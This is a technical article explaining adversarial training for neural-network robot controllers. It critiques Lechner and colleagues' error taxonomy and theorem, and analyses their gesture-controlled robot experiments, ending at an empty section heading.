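# Adversarial training and new kinds of error in robot controllers

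## What adversarial training does to a robot's controller

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to withstand inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) reported that this method, and a broader version they devised, made a small wheeled robot worse at its ordinary work. The network with ordinary training drove best, although an attacker could have made it crash the robot. The networks trained with the broader version were provably immune to that attack but failed at everyday driving.

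The paper went against a common practice in its field. In written comments for TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, Lechner complained that authors often call neural networks unsafe for robots because attackers can fool them, then offer a new hardening method as the solution. Lechner pointed out that such methods "do not come for free".

### Two training objectives

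A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands. Write it as a function $f_\theta$. Readings $x$ go in, a command $f_\theta(x)$ comes out, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix what it computes. The training data are $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each a recorded reading with the right command for it. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output lies from the right one. Standard training (also called empirical risk minimisation) looks for the weights with the smallest average loss $R(\theta)$, where

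$$R(\theta)=\frac{\mathcal{L}\big(y_1,f_\theta(x_1)\big)+\dots+\mathcal{L}\big(y_n,f_\theta(x_n)\big)}{n}$$

Software does this by gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

That formula does not cover inputs that are close to the training examples but not among them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a different answer. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. They explain that if a network responds roughly linearly to $d$ input values, with weights of average size $m$, then shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the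 worst direction moves the output by about $\varepsilon m d$. Each shift is invisible, but the effects add up across the thousands of values in an image.

Adversarial training puts the altered inputs into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\tilde{x}:\ \|\tilde{x}-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)$$

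Here $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version of the example $x_i$, and $\|\tilde{x}-x_i\|$ is the largest change to any single value. The attack radius $\varepsilon$ caps that change. For images it counts steps on the 0–255 colour scale, so a radius of 8 lets each colour value move by about 3% of its range. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst altered version of each example, given the current weights. Training minimizes the average of these losses over the weights. When $\varepsilon = 0$, $\tilde{x}$ must equal $x_i$, and the objective reduces to the standard one.

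The software attacks the current network, updates the weights on the altered inputs with their original labels, then repeats both steps on the updated network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, estimate that this typically takes more than ten times as much computation as standard training.

### Attacks, and what they miss

The maximum is the hard part. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step:

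$$\tilde{x} = x_i + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(y_i, f_\theta(x_i))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ holds one number per input value, positive where raising that value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, so every value moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, this gives exactly the worst input, because the slope for each value has the same sign everywhere. A deep network's loss is curved, so brightening one pixel may raise the loss at the starting point but lower it once the other pixels have changed. A single long step does not account for this. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed to be fast, not optimal.

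Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(y_i, f_\theta(x^{t}))\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves any value beyond the radius back to the boundary. The method is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. Attackers usually run it from several random starting points, since a run can end at a local maximum that is lower than others.

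A gradient-based attack can miss alterations that fool the network. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images and found many separate peaks in the loss, of nearly the same height and with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. For a picture of a handwritten 8, the worst alteration found with 200 steps and ten random restarts was still classified as an 8. An exhaustive search within the same radius found an alteration that the network classified as a 2.

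Exhaustive search is impractical for networks of a useful size. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) note in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* that deciding whether any successful attack exists around even one input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to run in a manageable time as the network grows. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst loss.

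### The price in accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a network gets right. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it gets right both unaltered and after any alteration within the radius. Nobody can check every alteration for a large network, so published figures usually give the share that the network still gets right under a particular attack, and a better attack may lower that figure.

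On easy tasks, adversarial training can improve both clean and robust accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on altered images of handwritten digits, the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on clean digits also fell slightly. On harder images the two goals conflict, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with a constructed case. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows these stripes exactly has perfect clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is zero because every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe's edge, and an attack can move it that far. A classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust, with 50% accuracy on both measures, but it is useless. Experiments are needed to establish how closely photographs resemble those stripes.

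The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the 2022 paper, Lechner and colleagues summarise earlier results as about 96% clean accuracy with standard training and 89% with TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues. TRADES adds to the ordinary loss a term that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on an input and on an altered copy. The 89% figure is for a small weight on that term. A larger weight increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy further.

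For the present position there is Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who compared 98 hardened CIFAR-10 networks with networks that had standard training.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius about 8 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 2019 | 95.29% | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | Zhang and colleagues |
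| Average of 98 hardened networks | 87.49% | 53.44% | Bunzel |
| Most robust of the 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| Best network with standard training | 99.5% | – | Bunzel |

The robust figures are not strictly comparable, because the TRADES rows come from a 20-step gradient attack and Bunzel's come from AutoAttack, a tougher set of four attacks. The tougher test strengthens the case for progress. The best hardened network is now more accurate and far more robust than the TRADES networks were, but it still trails the best standard network by almost six points of accuracy. Some of that gap reflects better architectures on the standard side. On CIFAR-10, the hardened networks trailed the best standard network by an average of 12 points, but the average gap fell to 7.6 points when Bunzel matched each one to a standard network with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has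 a hundred classes, the matched gap was 17.5 points. The newest hardened networks in the comparison date from 2024.

A network's accuracy depends heavily on the attack's radius. One network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) correctly classifies 94.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 82.62% at a radius of 2 and 48.27% at a radius of 8. Training against a stronger attack does not reliably make a network much more robust. In a comparison from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), enlarging the radius partway through training cut a network's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

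### From small neighbourhoods to safety domains

A robot's designer may care less about imperceptible noise than about a rule, such as never driving forward when something stands right in front. Lechner and colleagues generalised adversarial training to cover rules of this sort. They replace the small neighbourhood around each example with a safety domain $D_i$, which is any connected set of inputs, together with a label $z_i$ that states what the network should do there. One domain might be every laser scan that shows an obstacle within 20 centimetres straight ahead, with "anything except forward" as its label. Most scans in such a set need not resemble anything in the training data. Write $M_i(\theta)$ for the worst loss that the network can incur on any input $u$ in domain $D_i$:

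$$M_i(\theta)=\max\big\{\mathcal{L}\big(z_i,f_\theta(u)\big):\ u\in D_i\big\}$$

With $k$ domains the objective is then

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\,R(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}M_i(\theta)\Big]$$

The first term, $R(\theta)$, is the average loss on the training examples, as in standard training. The second is the worst loss on each domain, averaged over domains and weighted by $\lambda$. When $\lambda=0$, training uses only the examples.

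Lechner and colleagues recover adversarial training by letting each $D_i$ be the neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ around a training example, setting $z_i = y_i$, and emptying the set of examples in the first term. The first term then involves dividing by $n=0$ and must be defined as zero. This leaves $\lambda$ times the min–max objective, and multiplying by a positive constant does not change which weights are best. If the examples stay in, the objective is a blend of clean and worst-case loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used an equal blend in 2014, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ with their one-step attack in place of the maximum.

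The training loop draws a batch of examples and a batch of domains, adds the gradients of the two terms and updates the weights. It then computes the worst loss over all the domains and compares it with a threshold $\delta$. The guarantee depends on training until that loss is below $\delta$. The published pseudocode continues only while the number of passes is under a set minimum *and* the loss is above $\delta$, so it could stop at the minimum while the loss is still above $\delta$. The "and" should presumably be "or".

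### Bounds that hold but overshoot

An attack cannot provide a guarantee because it may miss the worst input. For their safety domains, Lechner and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values. The resulting range is certain to contain every possible output, but it may also include outputs the network cannot produce.

Gowal and colleagues describe the arithmetic for one layer. Each incoming range has a centre $\mu$ and a half-width $r$. If the layer multiplies by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$, the new centres are $W\mu + b$ and the new half-widths are $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with its minus signs removed. If the layer applies a function that never decreases, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the ends of the new range are the function's values at the ends of the old one. The whole calculation takes about as much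 computation as running the network twice.

If a network's first layer copies an input $x$ between 0 and 1 into two units, and its second layer subtracts one unit from the other, the true output is always $x - x = 0$. In interval arithmetic, each unit has the range $[0,1]$, with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5. The subtraction has weights $1$ and $-1$, so the new centre is $0.5-0.5=0$ and the new half-width is $0.5+0.5=1$, which gives a computed range of $[-1,1]$. This range contains the true output, so the guarantee holds, but the bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent. It allows for one unit being 1 while the other is 0, which cannot happen because both units hold the same number.

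Suppose the safety rule for this toy network were "the output must stay below 0.5". The network always satisfies this rule, but interval bound propagation cannot prove it. Training on the bound would then change the weights even though the network is already safe. This effect is partly deliberate. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that training on interval bounds steers the weights towards networks that the same method can verify as safe. Gowal and colleagues found that the bounds tightened considerably during training, but to achieve this they had to start with a radius of zero and raise it slowly.

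At a radius of 8, their best CIFAR-10 network still had a verified error rate of 67.96%, so they could guarantee the right answer for only about a third of the test images. Interval bounds are still used despite this, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places them at the core of all recent leading methods for training networks with guarantees.

### Why an error rate is not enough

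The accuracies above were all measured on separate images, but a robot works in a closed loop, where each command moves the robot and so changes what its sensors pick up next. "In robotics, it matters 'where' errors occur," Lechner told TechTalks. The article gives the example of two networks that are each wrong 5% of the time. One makes its mistakes sporadically, while the other makes several in a row and crashes the robot.

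If a robot received ten commands a second and travelled at half a metre per second, one wrong "forward" would carry it five centimetres before the next command corrected it. Ten in a row would carry it half a metre, perhaps into a wall. A network that scatters its errors would get the same score on a test set as one that makes the same number in a row. The severity of a mistake also matters. In Lechner's example, a network mistakes a truck for a car or for a pedestrian. These count equally as errors but could have very different consequences on a road.

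Lechner and colleagues call the pattern of a controller's mistakes its error profile, and they distinguish transient, conditional and systematic errors. Even an isolated mistake can be harmful when commands start or stop the robot, as hand gestures did in their experiment, because one misreading is enough to set it moving.

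## Three kinds of error, and the argument that worst-case training causes them

Lechner and colleagues classify a controller's errors by where its loss is high. They write $\mathbb{D}$ for the set of possible sensor readings, each paired with its correct command, and assume this set is finite because sensors and motors have limited precision. The definition of each kind of error needs a threshold $\eta$ that separates high loss from low loss.

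### The definitions and some hard cases

A transient error is a high loss at a single input whose close neighbours all have a low loss. The pair $(x',y')$ is a transient error if

$$\mathcal{L}\big(y',f_\theta(x')\big)>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y},f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)<\eta$$

for every other pair $(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})$ whose reading lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x'$. The consequences depend on what the output controls. Lechner (2022), in *Learning Verifiable Representations*, a doctoral thesis that revises these definitions, gives the example of a car that processes 30 frames a second and misses another vehicle in one of them. The next frame corrects the mistake. A robot arm that wrongly classifies the space below it as free, even once, may drop a heavy object on whatever is there.

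This definition works only because $\mathbb{D}$ is finite. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, and so does the usual loss. If the loss at $x'$ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, then every input close enough to $x'$ with the same correct command also has a loss above 0.5. An isolated error is therefore impossible if inputs can take any value. In a digital image, brightness changes in whole steps, so the region of high loss around $x'$ may contain no other possible image. The thesis avoids the need for a finite $\mathbb{D}$ by using two radii, $\varepsilon_1>\varepsilon_2>0$. The loss must be low at distances between $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_1$, but it may be high at smaller distances.

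Despite the name, the definition of a transient error doesn't involve time. If a parked robot's camera keeps producing the same image, a transient error on that image will recur in every frame.

A systematic error is a high loss everywhere:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(y,f_\theta(x)\big)>\eta\quad\text{for all }(x,y)\in\mathbb{D}$$

A car that always steers two degrees too far to the left would be an example. Whether a controller counts as systematically wrong depends heavily on the threshold. Classifiers usually give the correct command a probability slightly below 1, so their loss is never quite zero. Since $\mathbb{D}$ is finite, some input has the smallest loss, and any threshold below that value makes even an excellent controller systematically wrong.

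In the thesis, Lechner replaces this test with a ratio, the average loss over $\mathbb{D}$ divided by the largest loss in $\mathbb{D}$. Losses of 0.2 on each of four inputs give a ratio of 1. Losses of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average but a ratio of 0.25. The ratio measures only how evenly the loss is spread, so a loss of 0.001 everywhere also gives a ratio of 1. Lechner suggests that an even spread may be preferable when a robot must perform acceptably in all conditions.

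A conditional error is a region $\mathcal{D}$ of the inputs where the average loss is high, while the average over the remaining inputs, $\mathcal{D}^c$, is low:

$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(y,f_\theta(x))\big]>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^c}\big[\mathcal{L}(y,f_\theta(x))\big]<\eta$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The thesis gives the example of a car that detects other vehicles well but consistently misses green ones. Green cars may be rare, so the overall error rate stays low, but the car will eventually hit one.

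Anyone who can choose the region and the threshold after seeing the losses can find a conditional error in any network whose loss varies. If four inputs have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the last input on its own is a conditional error for $\eta=0.15$. The term is informative only if the region is chosen for some other reason, such as a safety rule. Lechner concedes in the thesis that the choice of thresholds and neighbourhoods is "subjective".

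### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns a network that has completed safety-domain training, which adds the worst loss on each safety domain to the ordinary loss. Let $U$ be the set of all inputs that lie in at least one safety domain. According to Lechner and colleagues, the average loss on new data is no higher inside $U$ than outside it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(y,f_\theta(x))\,\big|\,x\in U\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(y,f_\theta(x))\,\big|\,x\notin U\big]$$

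If the two averages differ, the inputs outside $U$ are a conditional error for any $\eta$ between them.

The theorem assumes "bounded generalisation", which means that the average loss on the training examples is no higher than the expected loss on new data. This usually holds, because training fits the weights to those examples. The theorem also assumes that the domains are bounded parts of $\mathbb{D}$ and that the data is "non-conflicting", which means that any training example inside a domain has the same label as the domain.

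The other premises involve a threshold $\delta$. When training ends, the worst loss on every domain must be at most $\delta$. The total training loss, which includes the safety term, must be at least $\delta$. The second condition is meant to exclude tasks so easy that the network fits everything almost perfectly.

Algorithm 1, the training loop, does not guarantee the first condition because its stopping rule wrongly uses "and". Lechner describes the correct rule in the text of the thesis, but the pseudocode there still uses "and".

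Given the premises, any new input inside a domain has the domain's label, so its loss is at most the worst loss on that domain, which is at most $\delta$. The average loss inside $U$ is therefore at most $\delta$. According to the proof, the average loss outside $U$ is at least the clean training loss (the average loss on the unaltered training examples), which is in turn at least $\delta$.

The argument about inputs outside $U$ skips a step, because bounded generalisation concerns all new data and not just the part outside the domains. The step can be filled in. Let $p$ be the share of new data inside $U$ and $C$ the clean training loss. The overall average on new data is $p$ times the inside average plus $1-p$ times the outside average, and it is at least $C$. Since the inside average is at most $\delta$,

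$$\text{outside average}\ \ge\ \frac{C-p\,\delta}{1-p}$$

Suppose the clean loss is 0.30, $\delta$ is 0.10 and a fifth of the data fall inside the domains. The outside average is then at least $(0.30-0.02)/0.80=0.35$. If only 1% of the data fall inside, the bound drops to 0.302, barely above the overall average. The second case may be more realistic for safety rules, since a domain can consist mostly of readings that a robot rarely encounters.

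### Where the proof fails

The premise about $\delta$ refers to the total training loss, but the proof needs the clean loss. For example, suppose there is a single safety domain, with $\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.10$, a clean loss of 0.05 and a worst loss on the domain of 0.10. The total is 0.15, so the premise holds. But the clean loss is below $\delta$, so the last step of the proof fails.

The conclusion can also be false when every stated premise holds. For example, suppose that a fifth of new data fall inside the domain, with an average loss of 0.08, and that the average loss on all new data is 0.05. The average loss outside the domain is then $(0.05-0.016)/0.80=0.0425$, about half the average inside, so the network does worse inside the domain.

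The simplest repair is to require a clean loss of at least $\delta$. A weaker condition also works: the expected loss on new data must be at least $\delta$. This covers a network that fits nearly all its training examples but does poorly on new ones.

A separate problem is that Theorem 1, as written, does not cover the paper's own laser-scan task. The proof assumes that the ordinary loss inside a safety domain can never exceed the safety loss, but it can when the labels are sets of commands. In this task, each domain's label is a set of four permitted commands: stay, backward, left backward and right backward. Suppose an obstacle is 15 centimetres ahead and the correct command is "backward". A network that confidently outputs "stay" obeys the safety rule, so its safety loss is close to zero, but its ordinary loss on that scan is high.

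Even a repaired theorem would not show that safety-domain training makes anything worse. It compares two regions of one network, whereas showing what the training causes requires a comparison with standard training. If a standard network has a loss of 0.30 everywhere, and safety-domain training lowers it to 0.05 only inside the domains, the new network has a conditional error for $\eta=0.20$, although it is better in one region and no worse in the other. Lechner and colleagues head the theorem with the statement that such training tends to cause conditional errors, but in this example the conditional error results from an improvement.

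Ordinary adversarial training, the subject of the paper's title, fits the theorem poorly. The paper treats it as the special case of the broader method in which the ordinary training set is empty, which leaves no clean training loss for the proof to use. Keeping the examples does not solve this, because each one then sits at the centre of its own small domain. Its loss is therefore at most $\delta$, and the average can reach $\delta$ only if every example has a loss of exactly $\delta$.

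The theorem does apply under the weaker condition about new data, but it only shows that the network does at least as well very close to its training examples as it does elsewhere. Standard training often produces the same pattern. There is also no guarantee that the loss of the gesture classifier in the experiments stays below $\delta$ near its training examples, because it was trained with the one-step attack.

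Proposition 2 connects the theorem to transient and systematic errors by treating them as special cases of conditional errors. For a transient error, it shrinks the region $\mathcal{D}$ to one input and compares that input only with its immediate neighbourhood. For a systematic error, it sets $\mathcal{D}$ to the whole of $\mathbb{D}$, which leaves no inputs for the second average. That average becomes zero divided by zero, so the definition of a conditional error does not apply.

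They conclude that adversarial training can lead to transient and systematic errors, since its domains are small and scattered across the data. But this does not follow from the fact that these errors are special cases of conditional errors. A method that causes conditional errors could cause only broad ones, and ruling this out would take a separate argument.

### Errors near the borders

An input has a new error if its expected loss is higher after safety-domain training than after standard training. In Implication 1, Lechner and colleagues argue that such inputs lie outside the safety domains but close to their borders. For example, if a rule forbids driving forward when an obstacle is within 20 centimetres, they would expect the robot to start misjudging scans with an obstacle at 25 centimetres.

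They add two assumptions to those of the theorem. "Locality" means that if two inputs are more than a distance $K$ apart, knowing the network's loss at one does not change the expected loss at the other. "Training stability" means that re-training a network leaves the expected loss at each input roughly the same.

The intended argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a new error lies farther than $K$ from every safety domain. By locality, the domains do not affect the loss there. Removing them turns the method into standard training, and by stability the loss there should stay the same. But a new error is by definition a place where the loss differs, so it must lie within $K$ of some domain.

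The preprint states the inequality in the wrong direction. It places new errors at a distance of *at least* $K$ from every point of every domain, which would keep them away from the borders. The proof makes the same mistake by applying locality to inputs closer than $K$, which the assumption does not cover. The correct statement is that an input with a new error lies within $K$ of at least one point in at least one domain. Reversing the sign alone would require the input to be close to every point of every domain.

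The corrected version still has problems. The paper uses Theorem 1 to conclude that new errors lie outside the domains, but that theorem concerns averages. If $\delta$ is 0.10 and the loss at some input inside a domain rises from 0.01 to 0.08, that input has a new error even though the domain still meets every condition.

The two added assumptions, locality and stability, are also not enough for the argument. If stability applies to any two trained networks, including one from each method, then the two methods have roughly the same loss everywhere and there are no new errors to locate. If it applies only to repeated runs of one method, the assumptions still allow new errors everywhere. Suppose safety-domain training raised the loss by exactly 0.1 at every input in every run. Locality would hold because knowing the loss at one input would reveal nothing new about another, and stability would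 hold because re-training would reproduce the same losses.

The argument requires that training on a domain leave the outputs at distant inputs unchanged. Neural networks do not generally work like that, because they use the same weights for all inputs. The simplest network multiplies its input by one weight. If training at $x=1$ lowers that weight from 1 to 0.9, the output changes by 0.1 there and by 1 at $x=10$. Networks with many weights can confine a change to a smaller region, but how far they do so has to be measured.

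### Re-weighting the data

Lechner made a more modest claim to TechTalks, calling the theory "limited" and saying it suggests that adversarial training in effect changes how much each part of the data counts. Lechner's thesis is more cautious still. It keeps the three error types in revised form but omits Theorem 1, Implication 1 and Proposition 2.

A small example shows how re-weighting can produce a conditional error, and it includes the comparison with standard training that the theorem lacks. Suppose a controller can output only one number $c$, whatever its input. Half the data come from region A, where the right output is 0, and half from region B, where it is 1. With squared error as the loss, standard training minimises

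$$\tfrac12c^2+\tfrac12(c-1)^2$$

The best output is $c=0.5$, with a loss of 0.25 in each region. If region A becomes a safety domain with label 0 and $\lambda=1$, the objective gains another $c^2$, which gives region A three times the weight of region B. The best output moves to $c=0.25$. The loss in region A falls to 0.0625, the loss in region B rises to 0.5625, and the average loss on the data rises from 0.25 to 0.3125.

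The harm in this example comes from the controller's lack of capacity. If it could give a different output in each region, it would fit both perfectly and the extra weight would do no harm. Safety domains can do more than re-weight the existing data, because they can also require the controller to use capacity on readings that never occur in use.

For this reason, a result about network size may support the paper's concern better than its own theorem does. In the thesis, Lechner cites 2021 work by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke on networks that fit their training data smoothly, meaning that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. For $n$ examples with $d$ values each, about $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit needs at least about $nd$. Lechner infers that adversarial training of a smaller network must introduce errors somewhere.

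Both of the robot's networks were smaller than that. The laser-scan network had about 361,000 parameters, while $nd$ was about 1.46 million (2,705 training scans of 541 values each). The gesture classifier had about 24 million parameters, while $nd$ was about 359 million (1,825 training images of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours). The count for images is probably too strict, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, and the classifier had already learned from a much larger set of photographs. The result also doesn't show where in the data the errors occur, which Lechner treats as a question for experiments.

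## The 2021 tests on a gesture-controlled robot

Lechner and colleagues looked for these errors on a small four-wheeled robot that follows a person. The robot has a colour camera and a laser rangefinder, which sweeps a beam through a plane and records the distance to whatever it hits. An operator starts and stops the robot with gestures. Once started, the robot should keep facing the operator from about a metre away.

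Only two neural networks and a two-state switch control the robot. The vision network classifies each camera image as "enable", "disable" or "idle" (no command from the operator). An "enable" puts the switch in its active state, and a "disable" returns it to the idle state. In the active state, the follow network turns each laser scan into a motor command. In the idle state, the motors stay off.

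### The vision network

The vision network began as a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, already trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. Lechner and colleagues adapted it to the gestures with 1,825 training images of their own. In the 2021 paper, they write that they retrained only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting such a small dataset. According to the thesis, however, Lechner first trained a new top layer and then adjusted all the layers for two passes through the data. The difference could matter for the results, because an altered pixel disturbs the early layers first, and adversarial training had little room to suppress the disturbance if those layers stayed fixed.

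The researchers trained three versions against the one-step attack, with radii of 0 (standard training), 1 and 2. The paper shows an image on which a change of two colour steps, which people cannot see, turned a stop command into an activation.

| Attack radius in training | Accuracy on training images attacked at that radius | Clean accuracy on validation images | Misread gestures on the robot |
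|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

In the second column, each network was attacked only at the radius it had trained with, so the column does not compare them under the same attack. The paper gives no accuracy for the standard network at radius 1 or 2, so readers can't tell how much robustness the other two gained. Both had very little in absolute terms. Random guessing among three classes would score about 33%. According to the thesis, 905 of the 2,029 images in the whole dataset showed no command, so a classifier that always answered "idle" would score about 44.6%, and no attack could lower that score. The radius-2 network scored lower than 44.6% on its own training images, and the radius-1 network scored only slightly higher.

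The radius-2 network's clean accuracy was 26.5 points lower than the standard network's, and it still was not robust. Its behaviour on the robot shows the harm done by training that failed to make it robust. A network that had become robust might have behaved differently.

The validation figures may also overstate the networks' performance. Lechner warns in the thesis that the validation images may come from the same times and places as the training images, in which case a network could score well on them and still do badly in a new room.

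For the robot tests, Lechner and colleagues ran each network through seven scenarios with a live operator, some with conditions that were absent from the training data:

| Scenario | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, drive forward, stop, start, drive backward, stop | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, with the operator in a surgical mask | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot facing direct sunlight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
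| Operator moves about but gives no command | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Robot starts under a desk, with a restricted view | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial light ("idle") | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Artificial light ("follow") | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 18 |

(The thesis describes the last two scenarios the other way round from their labels, so it is unclear which of them produced three errors.)

A misreading counted only if it switched the robot on or off without a command, so the count excluded missed commands. If the vision network classified an operator's "stop" signal as "idle", the robot would keep driving. This may be the most dangerous mistake the network can make.

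The jump from 2 misreadings to 18 is too large to blame on a few unlucky moments. If two networks were equally error-prone and their errors were independent, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur about four times in 10,000. Luck in training is harder to rule out. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so a second network trained at radius 2 might have misread 5 gestures, or 40. Lechner and colleagues report only one network per radius and no repeated runs. They later filled part of this gap by retraining networks for both tasks with five random seeds.

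The tie between radius 0 and radius 1 is even weaker evidence, because with two errors each, one network could easily be several times as error-prone as the other. Still, in the robot tests, mild adversarial training did no visible harm, and standard training did not prevent misreadings.

### The follow network

The follow network receives 541 distances in each scan. SICK (2026), the rangefinder's maker, lists a 270-degree field of view for one model in the series, which gives 541 readings at half-degree intervals. The network picks one of seven commands: stay, or drive forward or backward, either straight, left or right. To choose correctly, it has to find the operator's feet in the scan. Lechner and colleagues collected 2,705 training scans and 570 validation scans, spread evenly over the seven commands.

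The researchers trained this network using safety domains rather than against small alterations, with interval bound propagation to certify that it would never output any of the three forward commands for inputs inside those domains. Each level has 240 domains, one for each of 240 positions in the scan. Assuming half-degree steps, these positions cover about 60 degrees on either side of straight ahead.

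| Safety level | Scans on which the network must not drive forward | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (standard training) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring readings of 20 cm or less, all others up to 3 m | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One reading of 20 cm or less, all others up to 3 m | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One reading of 20 cm or less, all others up to 4 m | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

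The standard network had no such guarantee. Lechner and colleagues found that it still output "forward" for a scan showing a large object 10 centimetres in front of the robot. At levels 1 to 3, the certificate rules out this error.

Lechner's thesis describes the certified networks as "guaranteed never to crash", a stronger claim than the domains support. At levels 1 and 2, a scan belongs to a domain only if every reading is 3 metres or less. If an obstacle stood 10 centimetres ahead but a single beam passed through a doorway and gave a reading of 5 metres, the certificate would not apply unless the software capped long readings, a step the paper does not describe. The domains also place no limit on reversing, and the 270-degree scan misses a quarter of the robot's surroundings.

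There is also reason to doubt a guarantee about readings below 20 centimetres, because the rangefinder's specified working range starts at 0.5 metres. SICK's data sheet gives this minimum, as does an overview of the whole series (SICK, 2024). The rangefinder may still return a number for closer objects, but SICK does not specify that it works at those distances.

#### Why accuracy fell

At levels 2 and 3, a change in a single reading can require the network to change its answer. Suppose the robot should drive forward on an ordinary scan with every reading under 3 metres. If one of the 541 readings, near the front, changes to 20 centimetres, the network must give a different answer, even if that beam has only hit a speck of dust. Adversarial training on images, by contrast, pushes a network to ignore small disturbances. Loose interval bounds over such a wide range of scans make the requirement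 even harder to meet.

Level 3 differs from level 2 only in allowing the other readings to reach 4 metres instead of 3, yet validation accuracy drops by another 20 points. With scans spread evenly over seven commands, a network that never chooses a forward command can be right on at most four sevenths of them, or 57.1%. The level 3 network scored 57.3% in training, which suggests that it had almost stopped using the forward commands. This satisfies the safety rule but leaves a robot that cannot follow anyone who walks away, which would explain why it failed all seven scenarios.

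Longer training, which is unrelated to safety, may have caused the smaller drop at level 1. According to the thesis, Lechner trained the standard network for 20 passes through the data and the others for 2,000. The level 1 network fitted its training scans slightly better than the standard network did but was right on 45 fewer of the 570 validation scans, which is consistent with overfitting. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports results for a standard network trained for 2,000 passes, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the longer training.

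The proof of Theorem 1 requires the clean training loss to be at least as large as the safety threshold $\delta$. A network that gets 99.7% of its training scans right probably has a very small clean loss. The paper does not state $\delta$, so this experiment may not meet the theorem's conditions.

The driving tests are a weaker guide than the validation scores. If the standard and level 1 networks were equally likely to fail a scenario, and two of their 14 runs failed, both failures would be the level 1 network's 23% of the time. Lechner and colleagues later inferred from the robot tests that acceptable behaviour needs a validation accuracy above 90% for the vision network and above 80% for the follow network. But the test results are consistent with any threshold between 71.9% and 92.8% for vision, and between 76.8% and 84.7% for following.

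### Which kinds of error appeared

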